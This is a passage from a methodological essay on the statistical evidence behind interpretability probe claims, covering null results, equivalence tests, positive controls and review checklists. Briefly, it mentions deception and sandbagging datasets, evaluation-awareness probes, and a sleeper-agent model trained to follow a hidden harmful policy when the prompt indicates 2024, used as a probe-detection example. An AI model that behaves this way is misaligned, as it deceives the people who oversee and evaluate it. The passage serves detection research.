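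Testing a probe on one out-of-distribution dataset gives only one sample of how well it transfers. Yoo and Skapars would have reported good transfer (0.874) if they had tested only the follow-up questions about insider trading, but 0.606 if they had tested only the sandbagging data. Treating their three datasets as independent samples of deception gives a mean of 0.73, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to the top of the scale. Adding more items to each dataset would barely narrow that interval. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because two of the datasets share a scenario. It also matters to test several types of distribution shift, but 54% of the papers that Stacey and colleagues surveyed tested only one.

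### Claims that stay within the original distribution

Researchers can reply that they only made a claim about new prompts from the templates they used, which a poor score on other data doesn't contradict. Some useful claims are this narrow. A company may want a monitor for one product and be able to collect data from that product to fit it, as in Kale and Vishwanath's tests on familiar applications. The company would have to test the monitor again whenever the traffic changed.

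The reply addresses how well the probe scores, but testing on a narrow population doesn't establish what the probe detects. In the familiar applications, Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes had nearly perfect AUROCs but also flagged 80% of the clean twins, so the name "injection probe" was doubtful even there. Calling something a deception probe or an evaluation-awareness probe implies that it responds to the concept wherever it occurs. Authors who don't want to test this can use a more modest description. For example, Devbunova's first probe can be described as distinguishing exam benchmarks from casual user requests, which its results of 98.8% and 0.0% fully support.

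## Null results and negative findings

Researchers also use probes to argue that a model doesn't represent a concept, or that fine-tuning has removed it. Their evidence is usually a null result, which is an estimate they can't distinguish from chance or zero. Their conclusion is a negative finding, which is the stronger claim that the effect is absent or smaller than a stated size.

Suppose the researchers in the hypothetical study probe for a second concept, using 100 prompts with the concept and 100 without, and get an AUROC of 0.53. If the true value were 0.5, a score at least this high would occur 23% of the time, so the result is null. But a true value of 0.57 could easily produce the same score.

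Researchers often mistake a null result for a negative finding. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant test.

### Rerunning a null result

A deterministic pipeline that has returned 0.53 will return 0.53 again on the same prompts, whether or not the model represents the concept. The strength of the evidence from a rerun is therefore

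$$\frac{P(\text{0.53 again} \mid \text{concept absent})}{P(\text{0.53 again} \mid \text{concept present})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The rerun can expose a one-off fault, such as a corrupted file, but every run will miss the concept if the script reads the wrong token position. Refitting the probe on other splits still uses the same 200 prompts. Another 200 prompts add evidence, and pooling them with the originals reduces the standard error from 0.041 to 0.029.

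### What 100 items per class can exclude

For *n* items per class and an AUROC near 0.5, the earlier formula for shuffled labels gives a standard error of about

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{6n}}$$

With 100 items per class, the standard error is 0.041. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is 0.53 + 1.645 × 0.041, or about 0.60, so the data can't exclude an AUROC almost as high as the 0.608 that Oladri and colleagues reported for their best layer.

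Researchers can also calculate the study's power, the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. If the true AUROC is 0.55, a study with 100 items per class has a 34% chance of a significant result. The true AUROC would have to be about 0.60 for the same sample to give 80% power.

### Two one-sided tests

No test can show that an effect is exactly zero. An equivalence test can show that it lies inside a margin δ that the researchers have declared negligible. The standard procedure, known as TOST, consists of two one-sided tests:

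$$z_L = \frac{A - (0.5 - \delta)}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad z_U = \frac{A - (0.5 + \delta)}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

*A* is the observed AUROC. At the 5% level, $z_L$ must exceed 1.645 to rule out values at or below 0.5 − δ, and $z_U$ must be below −1.645 to rule out values at or above 0.5 + δ. The researchers report the larger of the two p-values. Passing both tests is equivalent to having a 90% confidence interval entirely between 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ.

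With a margin of 0.05, the AUROC of 0.53 gives p-values of 0.025 for the lower test and 0.31 for the upper one, so the study fails the equivalence test. No result could have passed, because even an AUROC of exactly 0.5 would have had an interval reaching 0.567, above the limit of 0.55.

Adapting Lakens's sample-size formula to AUROC gives

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2})^2}{6\,\delta^2} = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{6 \times 0.05^2} \approx 570$$

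items per class for 80% power, where α is the significance level and β is the chance of failing to confirm equivalence. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The formula assumes that the true AUROC is exactly 0.5. If it is 0.52, which is still inside the margin, the study needs about 1,150 items per class. Prompts built from templates need the clustered standard error, which raises these numbers further.

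Lakens points out that combining an equivalence test with an ordinary significance test gives four possible outcomes. For a margin of 0.05, they look like this:

| Items per class | AUROC | 90% interval | Different from 0.5? | Inside the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 570 | 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.54 | No | Yes |
| 570 | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.57 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.51 to 0.53 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.46 to 0.60 | No | No |

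Only the rows with "Yes" in the last column support a negative finding. With 5,000 items per class, researchers can detect an effect and show that it is negligible.

The margin should depend on how people will use the result. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients with back pain, who start to feel "slightly better" after a change of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale. Developers of a monitoring probe could similarly work out the lowest AUROC at which it would catch enough cases to be worth running. A claim about what a model represents has no such natural threshold. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to test. With 100 items per class, that margin is 0.12, which would include an AUROC of 0.61, though few readers would call that negligible.

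### Bayes factors for a null result

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

$$\mathrm{BF}_{01} = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}{p(\text{data} \mid \text{some effect})}$$

A Bayes factor of 5 in favor of the null means that the data are five times as probable if there is no effect as if there is one. By a common convention, values between 1/3 and 3 are inconclusive.

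"Some effect" predicts nothing until researchers say how large they expect it to be. Suppose they describe the possible differences from 0.5 by a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. With *z* = (*A* − 0.5)/SE, the Bayes factor is

$$\mathrm{BF}_{01} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{SE}^2}}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2}\right)$$

| Expected size of an effect (τ) | 100 per class, AUROC 0.53 | 570 per class, AUROC 0.51 |
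|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.10 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.20 | 3.9 | 9.9 |

Within each column, the evidence for the null triples as τ rises from 0.05 to 0.20, even though the data are the same. A larger τ puts more weight on large effects, which makes a score near 0.5 less likely under the alternative and so strengthens the evidence for the null. Researchers therefore have to choose τ before they see the data, just as they do with a margin. The two methods also test different hypotheses. With 5,000 items per class and an AUROC of 0.52, a Bayes factor with τ = 0.1 would be strong evidence against an effect of exactly zero, while the equivalence test would confirm that the effect is negligible.

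### One confirmed null and one unresolved

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, used both methods to study sycophancy. A user objects to a model's answer and asserts a different one, and the researchers record how often the model adopts it. They tested whether it matters if the instruction to answer concisely comes with the question or with the objection. They sampled 20 replies per item at temperature 0.7 to catch behaviour that greedy decoding would miss.

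For Qwen3-4B on free-form questions, moving the instruction changed the rate by +0.7 percentage points. An equivalence test on 196 items, with a margin of 4.5 points fixed in advance, passed narrowly (p = 0.0415). These figures imply a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the test would have failed with a margin of 4 points. The Bayes factor was 11.89 in favour of no effect, close to what a widely used default prior would give. That prior puts half its probability on effects larger than about 0.7 standard deviations, or roughly 22 points here, so the Bayes factor is mainly evidence against effects much larger than the 4.5-point margin.

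The confirmed null also covers only one version of the prompt. When the objection named a specific answer, the same move changed the rate by −4.8 points (p = 0.26), an estimate outside the margin. The 0.7 is also an average of opposite changes. Among questions the model first answered correctly, the rate at which it gave in fell from 32.8% to 28.8%, so it must have risen among the others.

The same model's result on multiple-choice questions stayed unresolved. The estimate was −7.8 points on 36 items (p = 0.10 in the main text, though an appendix table gives 0.017), and Gupta and colleagues give a margin of 15.2 points because of the small sample. A margin that grows as the sample shrinks reflects the limits of the test, so it can't establish which changes are negligible, especially in a paper that treats a change of 5.1 points in another model as a real effect. A rerun with 16-bit instead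 of 4-bit weights gave −11.1 points (p = 0.0455), so reporting the original result as "no effect" would probably have been wrong.

### Margins chosen after seeing the data

Researchers who choose an equivalence margin after seeing their results can always pick one that those results pass. Campbell and Gustafson (2018) discuss this problem in clinical trials in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*. A test has little power if the margin is too small, and passing it means nothing if the margin is too large. They add that nobody knows how much choosing the margin late biases the conclusion.

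Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, propose dropping the fixed margin and reporting the tightest bound that the data support. For an effect μ, the bound $\hat\Delta_\alpha$ satisfies

$$\Pr(\mu < \hat\Delta_\alpha) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

In the example with 100 items per class, the researchers would report that the AUROC is below 0.60, with an error rate of 5%. Readers can compare 0.60 with whatever threshold matters to them.

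Critics object that data always pass a margin computed from them, so passing isn't a test. One critic, Ng, calculated that an identical second experiment would pass the same margin only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the bound should be judged by its usefulness for decisions. Someone whose losses grow with μ can convert it into a limit on those losses, while a pass at one fixed margin helps only if the decision depends on that exact value. Both sides are right, but about different claims. "The AUROC is below 0.60" is a valid confidence limit, but "we confirmed equivalence at a margin of 0.10" would wrongly imply that the study could have failed.

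The proposal requires researchers to fix the error rate α in advance. If they compute bounds at many error rates and pick the most attractive, the guarantee no longer holds. Koobs and Koning address this problem with e-values, measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. Bounds built from e-values remain valid, in an average sense, even when researchers choose the error rate afterwards.

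### A tight bound on introspection

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) reported an upper bound on how well open models detected changes to their own activations. He altered activations in some trials, left them unchanged in matched sham trials, and asked the models, under greedy decoding, whether their computation had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of real and sham trials, the yes-or-no answers distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. The advantage over chance is below 0.0011 at the 5% level. Ferrara's headline bound is a more cautious 0.0015, at p < 0.0001.

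The 11,216 pairs come from only two of the eight models tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and from 384 benchmark questions used repeatedly. Some of the other models had as few as 10 or 12 usable pairs, too few to support a bound anywhere near 0.11 points.

The bound is also tighter than expected from the number of pairs, because the answers hardly varied. Qwen almost always answered that nothing had changed, and Mistral almost always answered that something had. If scores varied freely, 11,216 cases per class would give a standard error of about 0.4 points and a limit of about 0.7. Real and sham trials differed by a net of about 16 pairs. The narrow bound is correct for these answers, since a constant answer carries no information, but it doesn't cover other ways a model might report a change. Ferrara also asked how confident the models were. Qwen's average confidence was 0.62 after a real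 intervention and 0.86 after a sham, and its confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. Qwen was the highest-scoring of eight models, and Ferrara didn't correct for choosing it, but the interval of 0.572 to 0.723 is well above 0.5.

The result also depends on how Ferrara handled replies that didn't follow the required format. Ferrara dropped the pairs containing them. Counting those replies as "no change" instead moves d′, another measure of discrimination for which 0 is chance, from 0.004 to −0.122, and the bound doesn't include this shift. Ferrara concludes that neither the positive nor the negative sign is meaningful, and that the evidence still doesn't show any ability to detect the change.

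### Positive controls

An equivalence test puts a limit on how well the probe scores, but it can't show that the probe would have found the concept if it were there. To show that, researchers need a positive control, a signal they know is present.

Ferrara used two checks. He fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report the intervention, and it answered correctly on all 100 real and all 100 sham trials, so the pipeline can register a success. Linear probes on the original models' activations detected the intervention with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%, so those activations contained information about it.

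Researchers who probe for a concept can plant a signal themselves. They add a known direction *d* to the activations of one class and subtract it from the other:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, y\, d, \qquad y \in \{-1, +1\}$$

The strength α of the planted signal matters because recovering a very strong signal shows only that the code runs. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) probed a model's early activations for its final answer to four-option questions. It committed to examining the real result only if the probe passed a planted control. The first version of the probe failed, and the paper recorded that attempt as uninformative. The revised probe recovered the planted answer every time at full strength and 88.2% of the time at a tenth of it. On the real activations, it scored 26.6%, against 25% for guessing.

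The reported z-score of 1.26 implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the data exclude an accuracy above roughly 29% for this probe. The researchers don't claim that the signal is absent, because the model may encode its answer differently from the planted code. They renamed this outcome from "No Early Belief" to "Final-Answer Signal Not Detected".

Planting a signal at several strengths shows how strong it must be for a method to detect it reliably. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), detection became reliable only when the planted signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the level measured in the real data, so the paper makes no claim about weaker signals. Detection can also depend on the method of analysis. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) tested three methods on a faint signal planted in image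 classifiers. Comparing the losses of two probes detected the signal in none of 20 runs on either of two classifiers, while a test designed for the purpose detected it in 11 of 20 runs on one and 10 of 20 on the other. A third method, which selected probes by accuracy, flagged 16 of 20 runs with the signal on one classifier but also 11 of 20 without it, so a control without the signal is needed as well.

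Successful controls don't make up for a small sample. In *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of physiological responses to sound, the controls passed and the analysis of individual people gave a clean null. The researchers then calculated that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. They warn that a null can be uninformative even with positive controls.

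#### Enough examples to fit the probe

The power calculation covers only the test items, but a probe can also fail because it had too few examples to learn from. Suppose activations have *d* entries with independent noise of equal size, and the classes are Δ standard deviations apart along one direction. A difference-of-means probe fitted on *n* examples per class then has an expected AUROC of about

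$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2\,(\Delta^2 + 2d/n)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take Δ = 1.47, for which the ideal direction would give an AUROC of 0.85, and 4,096 entries. With 100 fitting examples per class the probe reaches only 0.57. With 1,000 it reaches 0.68, and with 10,000 it reaches 0.81. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the loss is usually smaller, but a null from a few hundred fitting examples may reflect nothing more than this. Researchers can check by fitting the probe on a quarter, a half and all of the data. If the score on a planted or known signal is still rising, the probe needs more examples.

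### When the probe was blind

Sion (2026) worked through most of these problems in *Before the Choice*. Gemma-4-31B read descriptions of small networks of paths and chose between two actions, A and B. Sion wanted to know whether the model's activations just before it answered contained the states along the path it was about to reject.

The preregistered test used 293 pairs of related prompts, more than the minimum of 180 that Sion had set, and counted a pair as a success only if the probe identified the correct state for both prompts. Guessing among six candidates would succeed on 2.8% of pairs. The probe succeeded on 2.0% and missed its criterion, while a baseline that used only features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%.

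Sion then checked whether the signal was absent or the probe was unable to detect it, and found that the probe was at fault. The probe matched activations to fixed vectors for the candidates' random labels, and it couldn't reliably identify even labels that were printed in the prompt. Simple linear probes read the model's choice from the same activations with 97% to 100% accuracy, so the activations weren't the problem. Twenty replays during the test run had reproduced the activations bit for bit, but this didn't reveal the fault in the probe.

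A new probe represented each label by the model's activation where the model read that label. The probe succeeded on about 69% of pairs, but this positive result was no easier to interpret because only two states existed at the relevant depth, one on each path. A decoder could therefore identify the chosen state and infer the other by elimination, and a control that did this reached 81.8%.

Sion therefore redesigned the task. In each new pair of prompts, the chosen path stayed the same while the continuation of the rejected path switched between two candidates, so guessing would be right half the time. The probe scored 0.479, but it also failed a positive control. Its accuracy at identifying a state on the chosen path was 0.399, below the threshold of 0.80. Sion called the result inconclusive and collected more data. As the fitting set grew from about 218 to 852 prompts, accuracy on the control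 rose from 0.394 to 0.752, and it reached 0.886 with a still larger set.

Once the control had passed, accuracy for the rejected path was 0.521 (interval 0.480 to 0.557, p = 0.18). This null is much more informative than the original one, because the probe could now detect comparable information about the chosen path. It is still not a negative finding, because Sion had set no equivalence margin, the analysis was exploratory, and the interval includes an accuracy of 0.55. If the true advantage was about 0.02, a new test with 600 groups of prompts would have had only a 35% chance of detecting it, so Sion didn't run one. The claim that the model doesn't represent the path it rejects would have been too broad in any case, because the probe reached an accuracy of 0.703 in prompts that stated the differing rules earlier.

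### Failed replications on another model

*Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a study of electrical brain stimulation, uses the "small telescopes" rule to judge what a null result from a second team means for the original result. The rule sets a threshold at the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. If the new data show that the true effect is smaller than that, the original sample was too small to provide convincing evidence for the effect, though the effect may still exist.

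Lakens applies the rule to a study with 21 people per group, which had reported that seeing organic food makes people judge others more harshly, and gets a margin of 0.48 standard deviations. A replication with 95 people in one group and 89 in the other found almost no difference and ruled out effects of that size (p = 0.004). For a probing study with 100 items per class and a one-sided test, the rule gives a margin at an AUROC of about 0.55.

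The rule assumes that the second study draws from the same population, and a null on another model doesn't meet that assumption. For example, in a 2025 introspection experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added concept directions to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept on about 20% of trials. An independent researcher repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-405B with two concepts and five injection strengths, and none of the 400 trials met the same criteria.

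Chance is unlikely to explain Llama's failures within the settings tested. If Llama had a 20% success rate in any one setting, the probability of all 20 trials failing there would be only 1.2%. But the 400 trials covered only two concepts. If half of all concepts worked on Llama, two chosen at random would both fail a quarter of the time. The researcher also used 8-bit weights and different injection software, either of which might have disrupted the effect.

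The attempt has a partial positive control. At high strengths, the model's replies filled with words related to the concept, so the injection did affect the model. But those replies were incoherent, and the researcher had no model of similar size known to pass the test in this pipeline. The criteria were also strict, since the model had to notice the injection and name the concept immediately, in coherent text. Ferrara cites work in which models detected interventions far more reliably than they identified them, and the null result doesn't rule out that Llama can detect an injection without identifying the concept.

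These results are not evidence about whether Claude succeeded on 20% of trials. In Machery's terms, the researcher changed a fixed factor, so this is an extension and not a replication. The null result does count against the broader claim that any large chat-trained model can do the task, because a single real exception would refute it. The researcher tentatively attributes the difference to Anthropic's training methods. One comparison can't establish that, since the models also differ in training data and probably in size, and the experiments used different numerical precision and software. Testing several other large models with more concepts would show whether Llama or Claude is the exception.

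### From one probe to every probe

Negative claims about representation need much more evidence than positive ones. Researchers can show that a concept is decodable with one probe that works at one layer, but to show that it isn't, they have to rule out every probe at every layer and token position.

| Claim | What it takes |
|---|---|
| This probe scores below 0.55 on prompts like these | An equivalence test with enough test items |
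| No linear probe at this layer would score above 0.55 | Also a planted signal of that size that the method recovers, and enough fitting examples that the score has stopped rising |
| No linear probe at any layer or position would | The same at every layer and position |
| Chat models of this size don't encode the concept linearly | The same in a sample of such models |
| The model doesn't represent the concept | No finite set of probes can establish this |

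The claim that activations do not contain a label can be false by definition, because under Pimentel and colleagues' theorem they contain any label that a person can read from the prompt. In Sion's task the prompt describes the rejected path in full, so the only open question is whether the model makes that information easy to read before it answers. Naming the kind of probe in the claim avoids this problem, as in "no linear probe at layer 20 scored above 0.55".

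A second kind of probe is worth trying before publishing a null result. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small model on Othello moves and tested whether probes could recover the board state from its activations. Linear probes did poorly at predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece, while probes with a hidden layer did well. Neel Nanda and colleagues then relabeled the pieces as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, and linear probes recovered the board almost perfectly.

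## Setting a confidence level and reviewing the evidence

The researchers in the hypothetical study reported "high confidence" that the model represents the concept. This phrase is useful to readers only if it comes with a specific claim and a rough probability. On the ICML (2026) review form, reviewers rate confidence in their own assessment from 1 to 5, but there is no scale for the authors' confidence in their claims. A simple scale would define low confidence as below 50%, moderate as 50% to 90%, and high as above 90%.

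Each of the five claims that an AUROC of 0.85 might serve needs different evidence to reach these levels.

| Claim | Low confidence | Moderate confidence | High confidence | Do extra seeds matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The pipeline gives 0.85 on these 400 prompts | One run, no code | An unchanged rerun gives 0.85 | Other people get 0.85 from the published code, on other hardware | One run with every seed changed is enough if the score stays the same |
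| 2. New prompts of the same kind would give about 0.85 | No interval, or a split that puts one template on both sides | An interval that treats templates as clusters | The same, plus a similar score on prompts written later | Yes, for random data splits and probes with random fitting |
| 3. The probe tracks the concept | A high score on the original kind of prompt | The probe beats text-only and random-weight controls, and passes one test that separates the concept from the likeliest cue | It passes several such tests that break different cues, in several framings, with pass marks set in advance | Only for averaging random controls |
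| 4. Other models show the same | One model | Several models from one family | Models from several developers, with the spread reported | Training seeds matter if the claim is about an architecture or training method |
| 5. The model uses the information | Any AUROC, however high | Removing the direction harms the task more than removing random directions | The same, plus a refitted probe that finds nothing, and a transplant that changes the output as predicted | Yes, for sampled replies and random control directions |

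One study can warrant different confidence levels for different claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal computations of neural networks, describes a probe for a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally when the prompt indicates the year 2023 and to follow a hidden harmful policy when it indicates 2024. Researchers built a difference-of-means probe from short exchanges in which the model answers yes or no to whether it is doing something dangerous. The probe detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers attributed this to triggered and untriggered activations lying so far apart that many directions separate them. The result supports claim 2 for that model, but it is weak evidence for claim 3 because a direction with a different meaning might also have worked.

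The transplant in the last row is called activation patching. Researchers take the part of the activation along the probe's direction from a prompt with the concept, and insert it while the model processes a prompt without the concept. If the output shifts towards the concept, the model can use what the probe reads. Barez and colleagues also recommend measuring specificity, which is the size of an intervention's effect on the target task divided by the sum of its effects on that task and a set of control tasks. If removing a direction lowers accuracy by 30 points on the target task and by 5, 3 and 2 points on three control tasks, the specificity is 30/40, or 0.75.

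### Updating on each piece of evidence

Claim 3 is usually the hardest to judge, and Bayes' rule shows how much each experiment should change one's view of it:

$$\frac{P(\text{concept} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{concept})}{P(\text{cue})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{concept})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{cue})}$$

"Concept" means the hypothesis that the probe tracks the concept, and "cue" means the hypothesis that it tracks something else that accompanies the concept in the prompts. All numbers below are invented for illustration.

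| Evidence | Chance if concept | Chance if cue | Probability that the probe tracks the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.30 |
| High AUROC on held-out prompts of the same kind | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Identical result on a rerun | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Pass on a test that separates cue from concept | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Failure on that test instead | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The first success raises confidence only a little, because a probe that follows a cue would often succeed too, and the rerun doesn't change confidence at all. The separating test is far more informative, even though a probe that tracks the concept fails it 30% of the time, for instance because the model encodes the concept differently in the new prompts.

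The final probability depends on the prior. After the high AUROC and the pass, a prior of 0.10 rises to 0.55 and a prior of 0.60 rises to 0.94. It also depends on the quality of the test. If a cue-following probe had a 30% chance of passing instead of 10%, the prior of 0.30 would rise to 0.61. Authors therefore can't compute a single correct probability for their claim, but they can state which cue the test was meant to break and how likely a probe that follows that cue would be to pass.

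#### Correlated tests

Suppose the probe passes a second separating test. Multiplying by 0.70/0.10 again would raise the probability from 0.83 to 0.97. This is correct only if the two tests are independent under each hypothesis. The general rule is

$$P(T_1, T_2 \mid H) = P(T_1 \mid H)\; P(T_2 \mid T_1, H)$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two passes and *H* is either hypothesis. The second factor has to take the first pass into account. If both tests came from the same template, a cue that survived the first would probably survive the second, perhaps with a chance of 0.80. A probe that tracks the concept might pass again with a chance of 0.95. The second pass then multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.80, and the probability rises from 0.83 to 0.85.

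Nyoma's six perfect transfer scores all came from one template, so counting them as independent successes would overstate confidence. If a success has a probability of 0.95 when the claim is true and 0.60 when it is false, six independent successes would raise a prior of 0.30 to 0.87. These six scores justify little more than the 0.40 that a single success would give.

Selective reporting also weakens a result. Suppose researchers try six independent versions of the separating test and publish only the one the probe passes. A cue-following probe with a 10% chance on each version has a 47% chance of passing at least one, and a probe that tracks the concept is almost certain to. The odds should then rise by a factor of about 2.1 instead of 7, which raises confidence from 0.40 to 0.59. A reader who doesn't know about the other five attempts will wrongly raise it to 0.83.

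### What conferences ask authors and reviewers

None of the current checklists at three major venues requires repeated seeds.

The paper checklist of NeurIPS (2026), another large machine-learning conference, has an item on statistical significance. Authors who answer "yes" should give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind their main claims. They should also state which "factors of variability" the error bars capture, how they calculated the error bars, and what assumptions they made. The checklist's examples of these factors are the train/test split, initialization, the random drawing of some parameter, and the overall run. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention prompt wording or choice of model.

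The older wording emphasized seeds more. *Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) reports that the 2021 checklist had a single line about statistics, a request for error bars, for example "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times". The 2023 version also allowed other information about statistical significance, and the 2024 version added the longer text on factors of variability. Researchers running a deterministic study can now answer "yes" with a bootstrap over prompts, as long as they state that the interval covers only prompts.

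Other items in the NeurIPS checklist are more relevant to an overconfident claim. The first item requires claims to reflect "how much the results can be expected to generalize to other settings". The limitations item includes a suggestion to discuss whether the work used only a few datasets or runs. The compute item covers whether the whole project, including failed experiments, took more compute than the reported experiments. A "no" is not generally a reason for rejection, but according to the guidelines, reviewers will not look kindly on a "no" about claims.

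ACL Rolling Review handles submissions for the main conferences in language processing. Its *Responsible NLP Research checklist* gives repeated seeds and Clopper–Pearson intervals as two ways to get error bars. A Clopper–Pearson interval is an exact interval for a proportion, calculated from the number of test items. If a probe classifies 340 of 400 prompts correctly, the interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.88, with no reruns needed. Authors must also make clear whether a number comes from a single run, an average or the best of several seeds. They should report how they chose their settings, including searches that they stopped early or that didn't lead to their best result.

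The instructions for reviewers leave more to judgment. The ICML form for ordinary papers has no question about error bars or seeds. Reviewers assess whether the claims are "well supported" and ask the authors roughly three to five questions, explaining how the answers could change their evaluation.

ACL Rolling Review's *ARR peer review guidelines* warn reviewers against asking for extra experiments by reflex. A paper needs enough evidence for its claim, and reviewers should list further experiments as suggestions. A reviewer who thinks the claim depends on a missing experiment has to explain why. Under this rule, reviewers can easily justify requesting a cue-breaking test if the paper's title names a concept, but would find it hard to justify requesting five decoding seeds when the probe reads only fixed prompts.

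### Stability measures in the 2026 review

Barez and colleagues go further than the conferences. They propose evaluating interpretability research on five dimensions, including stability, and give three example measures of stability.

**Cross-seed agreement** applies a method under *K* seeds and averages the similarity of every pair of results:

$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Align}(F_i, F_j)$$

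For a probe, $F_i$ could be the direction found under seed *i*, and Align could be the cosine between two directions. If no step in the pipeline uses the seed, the cosine is exactly 1, which confirms that the seed has no effect but provides no evidence about the concept.

**Hyperparameter sensitivity** divides the range of a score *m* by its mean across reasonable settings:

$$\frac{\max m - \min m}{\text{mean of } m}$$

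The formula needs adjusting for AUROC, because guessing scores 0.5 rather than zero. Suppose four choices of penalty give AUROCs of 0.79, 0.83, 0.85 and 0.85. Dividing the range by the mean gives 0.06/0.83, or 0.07. Subtracting 0.5 from each score first gives 0.06/0.33, or 0.18, which better describes how much the probe's success depends on the setting. The range also tends to grow as researchers try more settings, so they should report how many they tried.

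**Paraphrase consistency** measures whether an intervention has the same effect *s* on reworded versions *x′* of each prompt *x*:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{x'}[s(x')]}{\mathbb{E}_{x'}[s(x')^2]}\right]$$

If removing a direction lowers the model's score by 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 on four versions of a prompt, the consistency is 0.89. Consistency is 1 when the effects are identical and 0 when they average to zero. A probe that detects multiple-choice layout could also get close to 1 if every paraphrase keeps the layout, so measuring consistency can't replace a test that changes the layout.

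For probing, the review recommends checking robustness "across seeds and sampled fitting sets". A new fitting set changes the examples that determine the direction, so it is informative even when changing the seed has no effect. The review also gives six standards for probing studies. Researchers should report control tasks, use the simplest adequate probe, test causal relevance, show results for all layers instead of just the peak, distinguish what a model encodes from what it uses, and evaluate stability across seeds and data splits. The review also recommends examining probes under different distributions, but does not include this in the six standards. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies and that its thresholds may lack a theoretical basis.

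### Should reviewers always require several seeds?

#### The case for a uniform rule

Authors can overlook a random step in their code, and a reviewer with a few hours for each paper can't inspect every line. Requiring five seeds from everyone would expose hidden randomness even if no one had spotted it in the code, and reviewers wouldn't have to debate each author's case for an exemption.

A single seed also makes selective reporting easy. If the AUROC varies between data splits as much as it did for Oladri and colleagues (standard deviation 0.080), the best of ten splits would typically score about 0.12 above the average. A reader of the paper couldn't tell whether the result was the best of ten attempts or a lucky first attempt. Averaging over five splits would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.036, so the best of ten averages would be only about 0.055 too high.

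These arguments are strong for random splits and for probes with random fitting, but weak for decoding seeds when a study uses only activations from prompts. One run with every seed changed exposes most hidden randomness and takes a fifth of the compute of five runs. A uniform rule could require that run from every study, and further repeats only from studies whose score changes.

Researchers can also choose things other than the seed after seeing results, such as the prompt format. In the evaluation-awareness study that left two prompt formats in its code, whether the smallest model's score of 0.211 beat Noël's control depended on the format. The score was 2.07 standard deviations above the control average of 0.148 in one format, but only 0.18 standard deviations above the average of 0.206 in the other. Repeating either format with a hundred seeds wouldn't reveal that the other existed.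 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a similar problem in brain imaging, where research groups analysed the same dataset to answer the same question and got different results.

#### The case against it

Critics of a uniform rule object that it requires work to produce a number everyone already knows. Four more runs of the hypothetical study would take 1,600 passes through the model. With the same compute, the researchers could add 1,600 new prompts, which would cut the standard error from 0.019 to about 0.0085 if the prompts were independent. They could also test the original items in four more framings. Unlike the reruns, either option could change the conclusion.

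The compute required is usually modest. Noël's main experiments, on ten models, took about six hours on one consumer GPU, and most groups could still manage five times that. Compute is a better argument against repeated seeds for large models that generate long answers. For small models, repeated seeds waste less compute than attention, because authors and reviewers may take five identical scores as proof that a result is robust.

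Recht argues more broadly against error bars in machine learning. Many recent benchmarks have a few dozen questions, and Recht thinks researchers should just look at the answers, since solving even one very hard problem can be interesting. Recht also finds it odd that NeurIPS has detailed rules for describing error bars but doesn't require authors to release their code. But Recht considers it sensible to check whether a randomised algorithm gives a stable result.

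A single answer can be enough to show that a model is capable of something. If a model solves a problem that no one thought it could, a confidence interval adds little. An AUROC of 0.85 does need an interval, because its importance depends on how much it would change with other prompts, and no single item shows that. Authors who believe that their seed does not affect the result should still show this, since the check takes minutes.

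#### Preregistration and open code

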